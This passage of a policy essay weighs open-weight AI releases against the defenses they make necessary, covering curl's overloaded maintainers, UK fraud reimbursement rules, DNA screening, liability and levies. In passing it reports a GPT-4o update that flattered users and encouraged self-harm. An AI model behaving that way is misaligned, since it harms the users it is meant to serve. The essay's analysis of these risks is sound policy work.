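The browser figure is the two-week average for patching a serious open-source flaw plus a wait of up to a week for the next release. A browser maker could complete this cycle at least five times in four months. Some users would still install the update late, so the window would close gradually.

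The yearly shutdown is an assumption, since maintenance schedules differ from plant to plant. Some operators take far longer than a year. The jyn.dev essay gives the example of a power grid running Windows Server 2012, which is 14 years old, and no plausible buffer would cover that. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* similarly says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

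The vaccine figure comes from Covid-19, when 332 days passed between the publication of the genome and the first vaccination outside a trial. But the formula overstates how much the buffer helps with vaccines, because scientists cannot start on a vaccine against a pathogen that does not exist yet. If an attacker releases a new pathogen, the 11 months begin when a laboratory sequences its genome, however long the buffer was.

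The screening figure is the time from May 2025, when President Trump ordered a replacement for the existing rules, to October 2027, when the new policy takes full effect. A law that also covered privately funded buyers would take longer, since Congress has not yet passed one.

Delaying open release by a year instead of two weeks would lengthen the buffer to between 16 and 19 months, long enough for the yearly shutdown and the first vaccine doses in the table. The screening rule would still arrive 10 to 13 months late. For rules like this, governments would gain more by acting before the first demonstration than from a delayed release.

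### When the buffer is shorter than it looks

Defenders can use the time before a capability is openly available only once they recognize the threat. Developers do not always anticipate what their models can do. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai trained the model to find security flaws, but the model also more than doubled its predecessor's score at exploiting them, which Z.ai had not intended. Tests can also give little warning of a jump in capability. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a set of long attack scenarios on which every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models solved some of them within a few months, and Kimi K3 did so by the following summer.

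**An older open model can be improved.** GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its gains came from further training. Anyone with GLM-5.2's public weights therefore had the starting point for a much better hacking model. Few groups could have afforded or carried out Z.ai's training, but more could make similar improvements with a cheaper method. Holding back GLM-5.3's weights would then gain less time than the release dates suggest.

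**Someone steals the weights.** A thief can use a closed model immediately, without the monitoring its developer applies to customers. That leaves no buffer against the thief, though everyone else may believe there is still time. Toner's approach therefore still needs the strong security for model weights that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend.

Society has had some warning because closed models have usually gained new capabilities before open ones. In Z.ai's own tests, the open model GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Mythos 5 at finding known flaws, but that lead is too small to count as a new capability. If an open developer moved clearly ahead, the only warning would be the time it chose to wait before publishing the weights. An open release has already come first in biology, where the protein-design software that got toxins past DNA screening was open source. According to The Next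 Web, the US government's voluntary reviews of new models do not yet cover open ones.

**The time goes to waste.** In June 2026, the leaders of the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations. Warning time can also run out despite hard work, as in Project Glasswing, whose partners found flaws much faster than open-source maintainers could fix them.

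**A published fix shows attackers the flaw it repairs.** The formula treats a defense as finished once it is in place, but software needs new fixes every week. Once a capable model is openly available, defenders' only head start on each fix is the time an attacker needs to turn it into an exploit, which was as little as 12 hours in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment. The four to seven months were enough to repair the flaws defenders found in that time, but they don't give the same protection against flaws discovered after the open release.

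## Who pays for the defenses an open release makes necessary?

Defenders pay for most of the defenses an open release makes necessary. A developer can call an open model's marginal risk low because banks, software maintainers and DNA suppliers will stop most of the added harm, but these defenders had no part in the release and are usually unpaid for the work. Economists call this an externality, a cost that a decision imposes on people who had no part in it. By late 2026, AI companies had promised defenders more than $1 billion, mostly as access to their own models.

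### Counting only the harm

Suppose a type of fraud costs victims $100 million a year and banks spend $20 million a year on preventing it. A developer then publishes an open model that would raise victims' losses to $150 million if the banks did nothing more. The banks spend another $30 million and hold the losses to $101 million.

| | Victims' losses | Banks' spending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
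| Before the release | $100 million | $20 million | $120 million |
| After it, same defenses | $150 million | $20 million | $170 million |
| After it, better defenses | $101 million | $50 million | $151 million |

An analyst who counts only harm would put the cost of the release at $1 million a year. The full cost is $31 million:

added cost = change in harm + change in spending on defense

The banks chose sensibly, since spending $30 million prevented $49 million in losses. But better defenses also make the release look safer. Kapoor and colleagues' procedure includes an assessment of how easily people could defend against a new risk, so an analyst could record the $30 million there, but a final verdict of "low marginal risk" would still not show it.

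The omission can reverse a decision. If the model brings its users $10 million in benefits a year, releasing it looks worthwhile at a cost of $1 million but not at $31 million. If the benefits are $60 million, the release is worthwhile at either cost, but the banks still bear most of the cost.

### curl's maintainers

Volunteers often supply the time these defenses take. The file-transfer program curl has perhaps 30 billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and servers, and no company owns it. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, works on it full time. In *The pressure* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), he wrote that security reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day. The team has to verify each report, judge its severity and, if the flaw is real, write a patch and a public advisory. This work took up almost all of his days, and his wife voiced concern about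 his hours for the first time.

curl once had a bug bounty, which paid people who reported genuine flaws, but the project closed it after a flood of worthless AI-written reports. Those reports had practically disappeared by spring 2026, according to daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Accurate ones replaced them, in greater numbers and without any bounty. Maintainers can throw out nonsense, but they feel obliged to deal with a real flaw.

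If curl receives 400 reports a year and its team spends three hours on each, the team spends 1,200 hours a year on reports. At $150 an hour, that work costs $180,000, and the people who send the reports pay none of it.

In July 2026, the curl team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, promised to keep supporting paying customers, which gave worried companies a reason to buy a support contract. *What the bliss taught us* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) reports that none did. Stenberg concluded that commercial users were not worried. They may also have been free-riding, since a company that expects the maintainers to return in August gains little by paying them in July.

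From October 26, curl asked people to report all but the most serious flaws in public, so that outsiders could help. Stenberg acknowledges that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix. Some of the burden has therefore moved from curl's maintainers to its users.

### DNA suppliers, schools and victims

DNA suppliers that screen orders have to pay for the screening. If reviewing each of the 1,010 flagged orders in the earlier example takes an hour and costs $100, screening adds about $1 to the average order, not counting the software. Most customers could afford that, but a supplier that skips the reviews can charge less. Screening companies also had to update their tools to catch AI-redesigned proteins, and no rule required the developers of the open-source design software to contribute.

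Much of the burden of fake sexual images is the time that victims and the people who help them spend dealing with them. Report Remove received 420 reports of faked imagery in the first half of 2026. If each report took ten hours of work by counselors, analysts, teachers and parents, the total would be 4,200 hours. Quick removal makes the harm look smaller because a count of the images still online leaves out this work. There does not appear to be a public estimate of what schools spend on such cases.

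### British banks since October 2024

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal persuades the victim to send the money. Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. Before then, reimbursement depended on a voluntary code. By March 2026, firms had returned £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in eligible cases, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026).

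*Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (Frontier Economics, 2026), which the regulator commissioned, compared the first year under the rules with 2023. Losses fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, and the share that firms reimbursed rose from 54% to 65%. The 65% is lower than the regulator's figure because it includes losses the rules do not cover. Because losses fell as the reimbursed share rose, firms paid the same total in reimbursements as before.

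The rules did not raise the industry's total reimbursement costs, but firms spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million more each year on preventing fraud, handling claims and complying with the rules. The burden was manageable for most firms, though one firm's reimbursement costs rose by 2.6% of its revenue.

Subtracting the extra spending from the £73 million fall in fraud leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year. That estimate may be too high, because scams that send money abroad, which the rules do not cover, grew by £39 million a year between 2023 and 2025. If the rules caused all of that growth, the net result would be between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain, even after adding £18 million for scams that victims had not yet reported. Frontier Economics still expects the true benefit to be positive, because fraud would probably have grown without the rules,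 partly because of AI. It could not measure how much AI contributed, and the evaluation does not separate open models from closed ones.

The UK's fraud rules make only payment firms pay, although 69% of cases begin on online platforms and another 12% begin with calls or texts. David Geale, who heads the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), has argued that technology companies need stronger incentives to stop fraud (Gerace, 2026, *Incentivize tech companies to stop fraud, PSR urges UK govt*).

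### Costs from closed models, benefits from open ones

Closed models also create work for other people. On November 5, 2026, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl's maintainers 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the last was wrong and came with a suggested patch that would have created the flaw it described.

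But the maintainers had asked to join the service, and many of the reports came with working tests and suggested patches. The same service had found one of curl's worst flaws in years. Stenberg writes on his blog that somebody else would probably have found the 45 problems anyway. AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of reports curl received over the preceding months, but Stenberg does not say which models were used, so the maintainers might have faced much of this work without any open release.

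We should therefore attribute to an open release only the spending it adds to what closed models already require. If closed models alone would have forced the banks in the first example to spend $25 million of their extra $30 million, only the other $5 million is due to the open model. Open models do, however, leave defenders with fewer people to negotiate with. Maintainers who could not keep up asked Anthropic to slow down, but they cannot ask the same of unknown users running an open model.

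Open releases also benefit third parties who do not pay for them. Besides privacy, Kapoor and colleagues list the ability to repeat a scientific experiment years later, since nobody can retire the model. They also argue that varied, customized open models may reduce the risk that a flaw in one widely used model causes many services to fail together. Developers earn little from these benefits, so charging them for every cost to outsiders without crediting the benefits would discourage some releases that do more good than harm.

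This is a good argument against making developers pay for everything, but it is less convincing as a reason to leave the costs with defenders, because the benefits often go to someone else. For example, a hospital that saves money by using a free model does not pass any of the savings on to the maintainers of the open-source tool curl.

### The least-cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a way to assign such costs in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that accident law should minimize the sum of the damage from accidents and the expense of avoiding them. Liability should generally fall on the party that can prevent the damage most cheaply, called the least-cost avoider, because that party then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the damage it prevents.

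Suppose an image model would lead to $1.5 million of harm in schools. The developer could prevent most of it by spending $200,000 on cleaning the training data, while 500 schools would have to spend $2,000 each, or $1 million, to prevent as much. The developer is therefore the least-cost avoider, meaning the party that can prevent the harm for the least money. For scam emails, the least-cost avoider is more likely to be a bank, because a bank can delay a suspicious payment, while a model cannot distinguish a phishing email from marketing. A developer liable for all such fraud could do little to reduce it except keep the model closed or not release it at all.

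An open developer can take most of its inexpensive precautions before release, while it can still clean the data, test the model and warn defenders. After release, other people are nearly always better placed to act.

The party that can fix a flaw most cheaply may still be unable to afford the work. Curl's maintainers can repair it more cheaply than anyone else, but making them liable would only drive them away. Pesoli and colleagues propose that organizations using AI to search for flaws should also pay to validate them and prepare patches before reporting them. They would judge these programs by the number of accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time. Anthropic's service does some of this, although curl's maintainers usually had to write the fixes themselves. The proposal suits companies with a budget and a reputation to protect, but it would be hard to apply to an anonymous person with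 an open model.

### Liability and proof

A victim who sues normally has to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the loss. Suppose an open model raises the number of frauds in a town from 100 to 120. The model caused 20 of them, but each victim has only a one-in-six chance of being among the 20. Without other evidence, all 120 claims would fail. Better evidence is hard to get, because the developer of an open model does not normally see how people use it.

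Courts have sometimes relaxed this requirement. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman blamed her cancer on a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy but could not identify the manufacturer. California's Supreme Court allowed claims against several manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. This approach would be difficult to apply to AI. The manufacturers had all sold essentially the same drug, whereas models differ in ability and safeguards, users modify them, and download counts are a poor measure of misuse.

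Many open developers earn nothing from a release. A university laboratory could not cover the losses from a wave of fraud, so full liability might stop it from publishing even useful models. A duty to take specific precautions before release would be easier to meet. Other open developers are businesses, such as Z.ai, which sells subscriptions to its models, and a law could require more of them. But a small laboratory's model can do as much damage as a large company's, so a rule based only on revenue would not cover some dangerous models.

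### Levies, insurance and public money

A levy charges a whole industry, so nobody has to trace a loss to one company. In the Home Office's *Fraud in the Digital Age* (2026), a review of British fraud law for the government, the barrister Jonathan Fisher recommended a levy on social media platforms and other digital and communications providers. Ofcom would run it, and the government could reduce or end it if fraud prevention measurably improved. In *The Fisher Fraud report*, Simmons & Simmons expects political difficulty because the most important payers are American companies whose government supports them against foreign restrictions. The payments industry wants ministers to extend an existing levy on economic crime to social media and telecoms companies, according to City AM's *Banks push for tech giants to share scam ad costs*.

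A shared levy gives each company only a weak reason to reduce fraud, because a platform that spends its own money on stopping it would share any reduction in the levy with competitors that did nothing. A levy on AI revenue would raise nothing from a developer that gives its model away, and would fall mostly on closed developers. The government could instead charge companies that sell access to open models, though people who run a model at home would still avoid the charge.

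If developers are liable, insurance can reward precautions, since an insurer can charge less for a model whose training data the developer has cleaned. But insurers need a record of past losses to set prices, and rare catastrophes provide almost none. If defenders buy the insurance, it spreads the cost among them without moving any of it to developers.

**Public funding** suits defenses that protect everyone, such as monitoring wastewater for new viruses. It spreads the cost over taxpayers, many of whom benefit from open models. But it gives developers no reason to be careful, and governments can withdraw it. US funding for such monitoring fell by more than half in 2026.

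### What AI companies and foundations have paid

Voluntary contributions do not require a court or a new law, and by late 2026 several were large:

| Funder | Amount | Form | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through Project Glasswing | Up to $100 million | Credits for using its models | Commitment from April 2026 |
| Anthropic, through Project Glasswing | $4 million | Donations to open-source security groups | Announced in April 2026 |
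| Seven technology companies | $12.5 million | Grants for open-source security | Announced in March 2026 |
| OpenAI | $1 billion | Subsidized models and products, training and support | Commitment from September 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | More than $130 million | Grants for "AI resilience" | Not yet final in mid-2026 |

The $12.5 million came from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Linux Foundation (2026), whose security programs manage the money. AWS presented it as help with the surge in AI-generated vulnerability reports, so the companies were at least partly paying for a burden that AI had created. The money would pay about 60 engineers for a year at $200,000 each. The reimbursement rules alone cost British payment firms several times $12.5 million each year.

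OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes a far larger commitment, to help defenders of essential services, but this help also brings OpenAI new users. A subsidy's stated value can also exceed its cost to the company. The OpenAI Foundation's grants are separate and, according to Zaremba in *Resilience in the age of AI*, cover the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people as well as biological and cyber defense. The foundation also expects to spend $25 billion "in the years ahead", but that sum includes research on curing diseases.

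The main contributors sell closed models, and they choose whom to help and for how long. Z.ai has offered open-source projects free scans. Scans and model credits are useful to a hospital or water company that has never had its software checked. But curl's maintainers already receive more reports than they can comfortably handle, and Stenberg has asked for money to pay more developers.

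## Should a defense that does not exist yet count when a release is judged?

A future defense should count somewhat in favor of a release when people can recover from the harm and correct their mistakes, as with most fraud. It should count little or not at all when one successful attack could be a catastrophe, because an open model's weights stay public even if nobody builds the defense. Even for recoverable harms, it should usually count for much less than its promised effectiveness, since it may arrive late or protect only some of the people at risk.

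### Three rules

Suppose a developer wants to publish an open voice-cloning model that criminals would use to steal an extra $100 million a year from bank customers. Banks are developing a call-back check that would stop 80% of these frauds, but none of them has it yet. An assessor could follow one of three rules:

- **Count only deployed defenses.** No bank uses the check, so the added harm is $100 million a year.
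- **Count feasible defenses at a discount.** The assessor estimates how much the check will probably help and subtracts that amount.
- **Release only once a named defense is in place.** The developer waits until the banks are using the check.

The first rule is hard to abuse because an auditor can verify which defenses people have deployed. But it gives no credit to a company that could add a second login factor within weeks, a kind of difference that Kapoor and colleagues' procedure is meant to capture. Discounting does capture it, but relies on forecasts that may come from people who want the release to go ahead. Waiting for a named defense avoids the forecast, but users go without the model's benefits in the meantime, and a few slow banks could delay the release indefinitely.

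Several proposals resemble the third rule. Thinking Machines, which publishes open models, proposes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* to widen access in stages, from monitored use by a few people to open weights, and only as far as the evidence supports. *Can open weight models ever be safe?*, from the Centre for Future Generations, proposes that assessors ask whether a model is safe under current conditions or what further safeguards would make it so. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, recommends tying a release to milestones, such as tested patches and support for organizations that could not otherwise deploy them. By that standard, a fixed delay like the two weeks for GLM-5.3 is useful only for the work defenders complete during it.

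### The discount formula

Under the second rule, the assessor multiplies three estimates:

credit = chance of being built in time × share of targets covered × effectiveness

Suppose the banks have a 70% chance of finishing the check before the release, and the banks that adopt it serve 60% of customers. If the check is 80% effective, the credit is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 34%. The expected harm then falls from $100 million to $66 million a year. Counting only the check's effectiveness would have given $20 million.

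| Forecast | Built in time | Targets covered | Effectiveness | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 90% | 90% | 90% | 73% |
| The bank example | 70% | 60% | 80% | 34% |
| Pessimistic | 50% | 40% | 70% | 14% |

The $66 million is an average of two quite different outcomes. Losses are $52 million if the banks finish in time and the full $100 million if they don't. Banks could survive either, but for a threat that could kill millions, an assessor should look at the outcome without the defense as well as the average.

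When attackers can choose their targets, the share covered in the formula should be the share of attacks that would face the defense, since an attacker can look for a DNA supplier that does not screen. For continuing harms such as fraud, an assessor can apply the formula to each year separately, because a bank check that arrives a year late still reduces fraud in later years.

Commey provides a way to estimate the first term when a developer gives selected defenders a model before the public. The defenders gain a head start only if they deploy their protection before the public release and before sophisticated attackers obtain an equivalent model elsewhere. If defenders deploy at a rate of μ per year, attackers obtain substitutes at a rate of λ per year, and the private period lasts τ years, the chance of a head start is:

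μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

If deployment takes two years on average (μ = 0.5) and attackers need three months (λ = 4), a one-year private period gives defenders an 11% chance of deploying first. An endless private period would barely change this, because attackers would still usually be faster. Cutting the average deployment time to six months would raise the chance to 33%. The test is strict for a threat like fraud, since a defense that comes too late to beat a foreign intelligence agency can still stop ordinary criminals.

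### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, rather than on keeping powerful AI away from dangerous people. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they respond to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it restricts people before any harm occurs, burdens companies that did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking.

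Like Toner, they argue that such restrictions are burdensome and would not prevent every leak. Controlling nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an inspection agency and decades of diplomacy, and has been enforceable partly because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck. A government that wanted to keep a capability from criminals permanently would therefore have to restrict open weights, then access to hosted models, and perhaps research too. The US government once restricted encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and officials eventually reversed those restrictions, and online banking came to depend on encryption.

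Defenses downstream of the model work no matter where the attacker got help. A DNA supplier that refuses a dangerous order stops a customer who used an open model, a stolen closed model or a textbook. A single breakthrough that makes training cheaper could leave a country unprotected if it relies mainly on restricting access to models.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best historical evidence comes from computer security. Defenders came to routinely use bug-finding tools that were freely available to attackers too. But the essay also describes an earlier period when 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites. Society adapted after attacks that it could survive.

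The argument gives governments good reasons to build defenses, but it does not show that anyone should count a defense before it exists. It is also mainly about what governments should forbid, so a developer could accept all of it and still decide to wait before publishing a model. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call the US government's work on resilience "underwhelming", which they suspect is partly because resilience requires Congress and many agencies to cooperate, while a president acting alone can restrict AI companies. An assessor who agrees should assign a low probability to a publicly funded defense arriving in time.

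In an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguished measures that would help however AI develops, such as early warning systems, from measures that could backfire if AI became superintelligent. They put open model releases in the second group and advised policymakers to pursue them cautiously.

### The case against relying on future defenses

The main objection to counting a future defense is that a release is permanent. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that OpenAI could not have done the same for its open model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

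A defense against an open model has to last as long as the model remains dangerous, but public programs can lose much of their funding before then, as US pathogen monitoring did in 2026. A program with a 90% chance of surviving each year has only about a 35% chance of surviving ten years.

Other defenses may never receive enough money to start. Bengio and colleagues explain that organizations tend to invest too little in resilience because its benefits are spread so widely. The UK AI Security Institute's seed grants for protecting societal systems came to at most £4 million, while private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024.

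Some threats also give defenders no chance to learn from failure. Bernardi and colleagues cite British road safety as an example of successful adaptation, in which speed limits and safety campaigns helped reduce pedestrian deaths. Officials could study thousands of accidents and adjust, but they might not get a second chance after the release of an engineered virus. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn that the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake.

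Defenses may be weakest just after a release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites early polling in which experts increasingly thought AI may favor attackers in cybersecurity, at least in the short term.

Both camps want stronger defenses, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access might help for a while. Their case is persuasive for fraud and much of cybersecurity, where victims can recover and defenders see many attacks, but it is much weaker for a pandemic. They are right that screening DNA orders works whichever model an attacker uses, but that is a reason to finish the screening system before releasing a model that makes it more necessary.

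### Two frameworks for release

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues published a framework that ties the threshold for release to society's resilience and sorts models into three zones. Under it, developers can publish green models openly, should restrict or stage the release of yellow ones, and should hold back red ones. If a model turns out to be red after its release, protection has to come from the wider ecosystem.

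The framework refers to society's resilience "at the time of release", which suggests that only deployed defenses count. But Tse and colleagues also expect open weights to strengthen resilience by giving defenders better tools. They say this lowers overall risk only if defenses improve and spread faster than open models improve and attackers gain access to them. A developer could use this forecast of stronger resilience to claim credit for defenses that its own release is supposed to produce.

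It is also unclear whose resilience should set the threshold. Attackers can use an open model against targets in countries with few defenses, so a threshold based on a well-prepared country would understate the danger elsewhere.

Özcan and colleagues are stricter. They want societies to prepare for misuse through public education, incident-response teams and joint exercises, but say this work must "reinforce, not replace" AI governance. They also say developers should not release a model they cannot release safely. On the most natural reading, preparedness protects people from the risks that remain after a careful release decision and does not justify a riskier release.

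Suppose hospitals get much better at restoring their systems after a cyberattack. Under Tse and colleagues' framework, developers could then publish somewhat more capable hacking models, which would use up some of the added safety. Under Özcan and colleagues' *Beyond the Binary*, the limit on how capable a published model can be would stay roughly where it was, so patients would get the full benefit of the better defenses.

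### Can anyone measure resilience?

Neither framework includes a measure of readiness. Tse and colleagues call for a "holistic judgment", and Özcan and colleagues do not say how much readiness is enough. Thinking Machines lists how to measure readiness as an open question.

Surveys are a poor substitute for measuring how well defenses work. Bengio and colleagues show results from a World Economic Forum survey that asked 409 people in 57 countries how prepared they thought their countries were for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The answers measure confidence, which may have little to do with how well those countries would handle an attack.

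Tests would be more informative. Auditors already place test orders with DNA suppliers, and they could also time hospitals as they restore their systems from backups. Software companies could report how many users install a security update within a week. Assessors should keep these results separate, because excellent email filters don't make up for poor DNA screening.

Even good tests would leave gaps. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated attackers need to obtain a substitute model, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, and how many attackers would be enabled only by a public release. In Commey's simulations of four release policies, keeping the model closed was best in 7.7% of cases when the assumptions varied within narrow ranges and in 32.3% when they varied within wide ones. Researchers can use a mathematical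 model to find which assumptions matter, but they cannot yet use it to decide whether to release a particular AI model.

### Moral hazard

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. Counting future defenses in favor of a release could encourage it, because the developer benefits immediately from the forecast that those defenses will arrive, and other people suffer if the forecast is wrong.

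Suppose a regulator lets the voice-cloning developer publish only if the expected added harm is at most $70 million a year. A change to the model's training would cost $5 million and reduce the harm by 30%, just enough to meet the limit. But if the regulator credits the banks' future check, the expected harm falls to $66 million, and the developer can skip the change. Without the credit, the developer would have to make the change, and the check, if it performed as forecast, would then reduce the expected harm to about $46 million. Giving the credit therefore costs bank customers about $20 million a year.

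Counting a defense before it exists may also weaken the developer's interest in helping to build it. Once the model is public, the developer has what it wanted whether or not the banks finish their work. If only deployed defenses count, a developer eager to publish has a reason to help the banks finish sooner.

The strength of these effects is uncertain. The first *International AI Safety Report* notes that protected companies may cut corners on safety, but calls the evidence mixed. Nobody appears to have studied the effect of crediting future defenses. A release could also push defenders to act. Narayanan and Kapoor would welcome it if fear of AI led governments to correct their long neglect of pandemic prevention.

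Closed developers have the opposite incentive. Commey points out that they earn money from controlled access whether or not it improves security, so they may prefer more restriction than is good for society. They also gain if assessors underrate future defenses. Estimates of those defenses should therefore come from someone who does not profit from either a high or a low estimate. Commey would reopen a release decision if promised defenses failed to appear. For an open model, that review could only affect the developer's next release.

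### Questions for an assessor

An assessor should be able to answer four questions before giving credit for a defense. Suppose a developer publishes a model with advanced biological skills in December 2026 and cites the new US policy on DNA screening as a defense.

1. **Who builds it?** NIST has to verify the screening services and suppliers have to use them, but NIST's part depends on funding that it may not receive.
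2. **By when?** The policy takes full effect in October 2027, ten months after the release.
3. **For whom?** It covers suppliers to federally funded laboratories. An attacker with private money could look for a supplier outside the policy, so the share of attacks covered may be very small.
4. **What happens if it fails?** The attacker would still need laboratory skill. If that barrier also failed, the first doses of a new vaccine might be 11 months away, and the developer could not withdraw the model.
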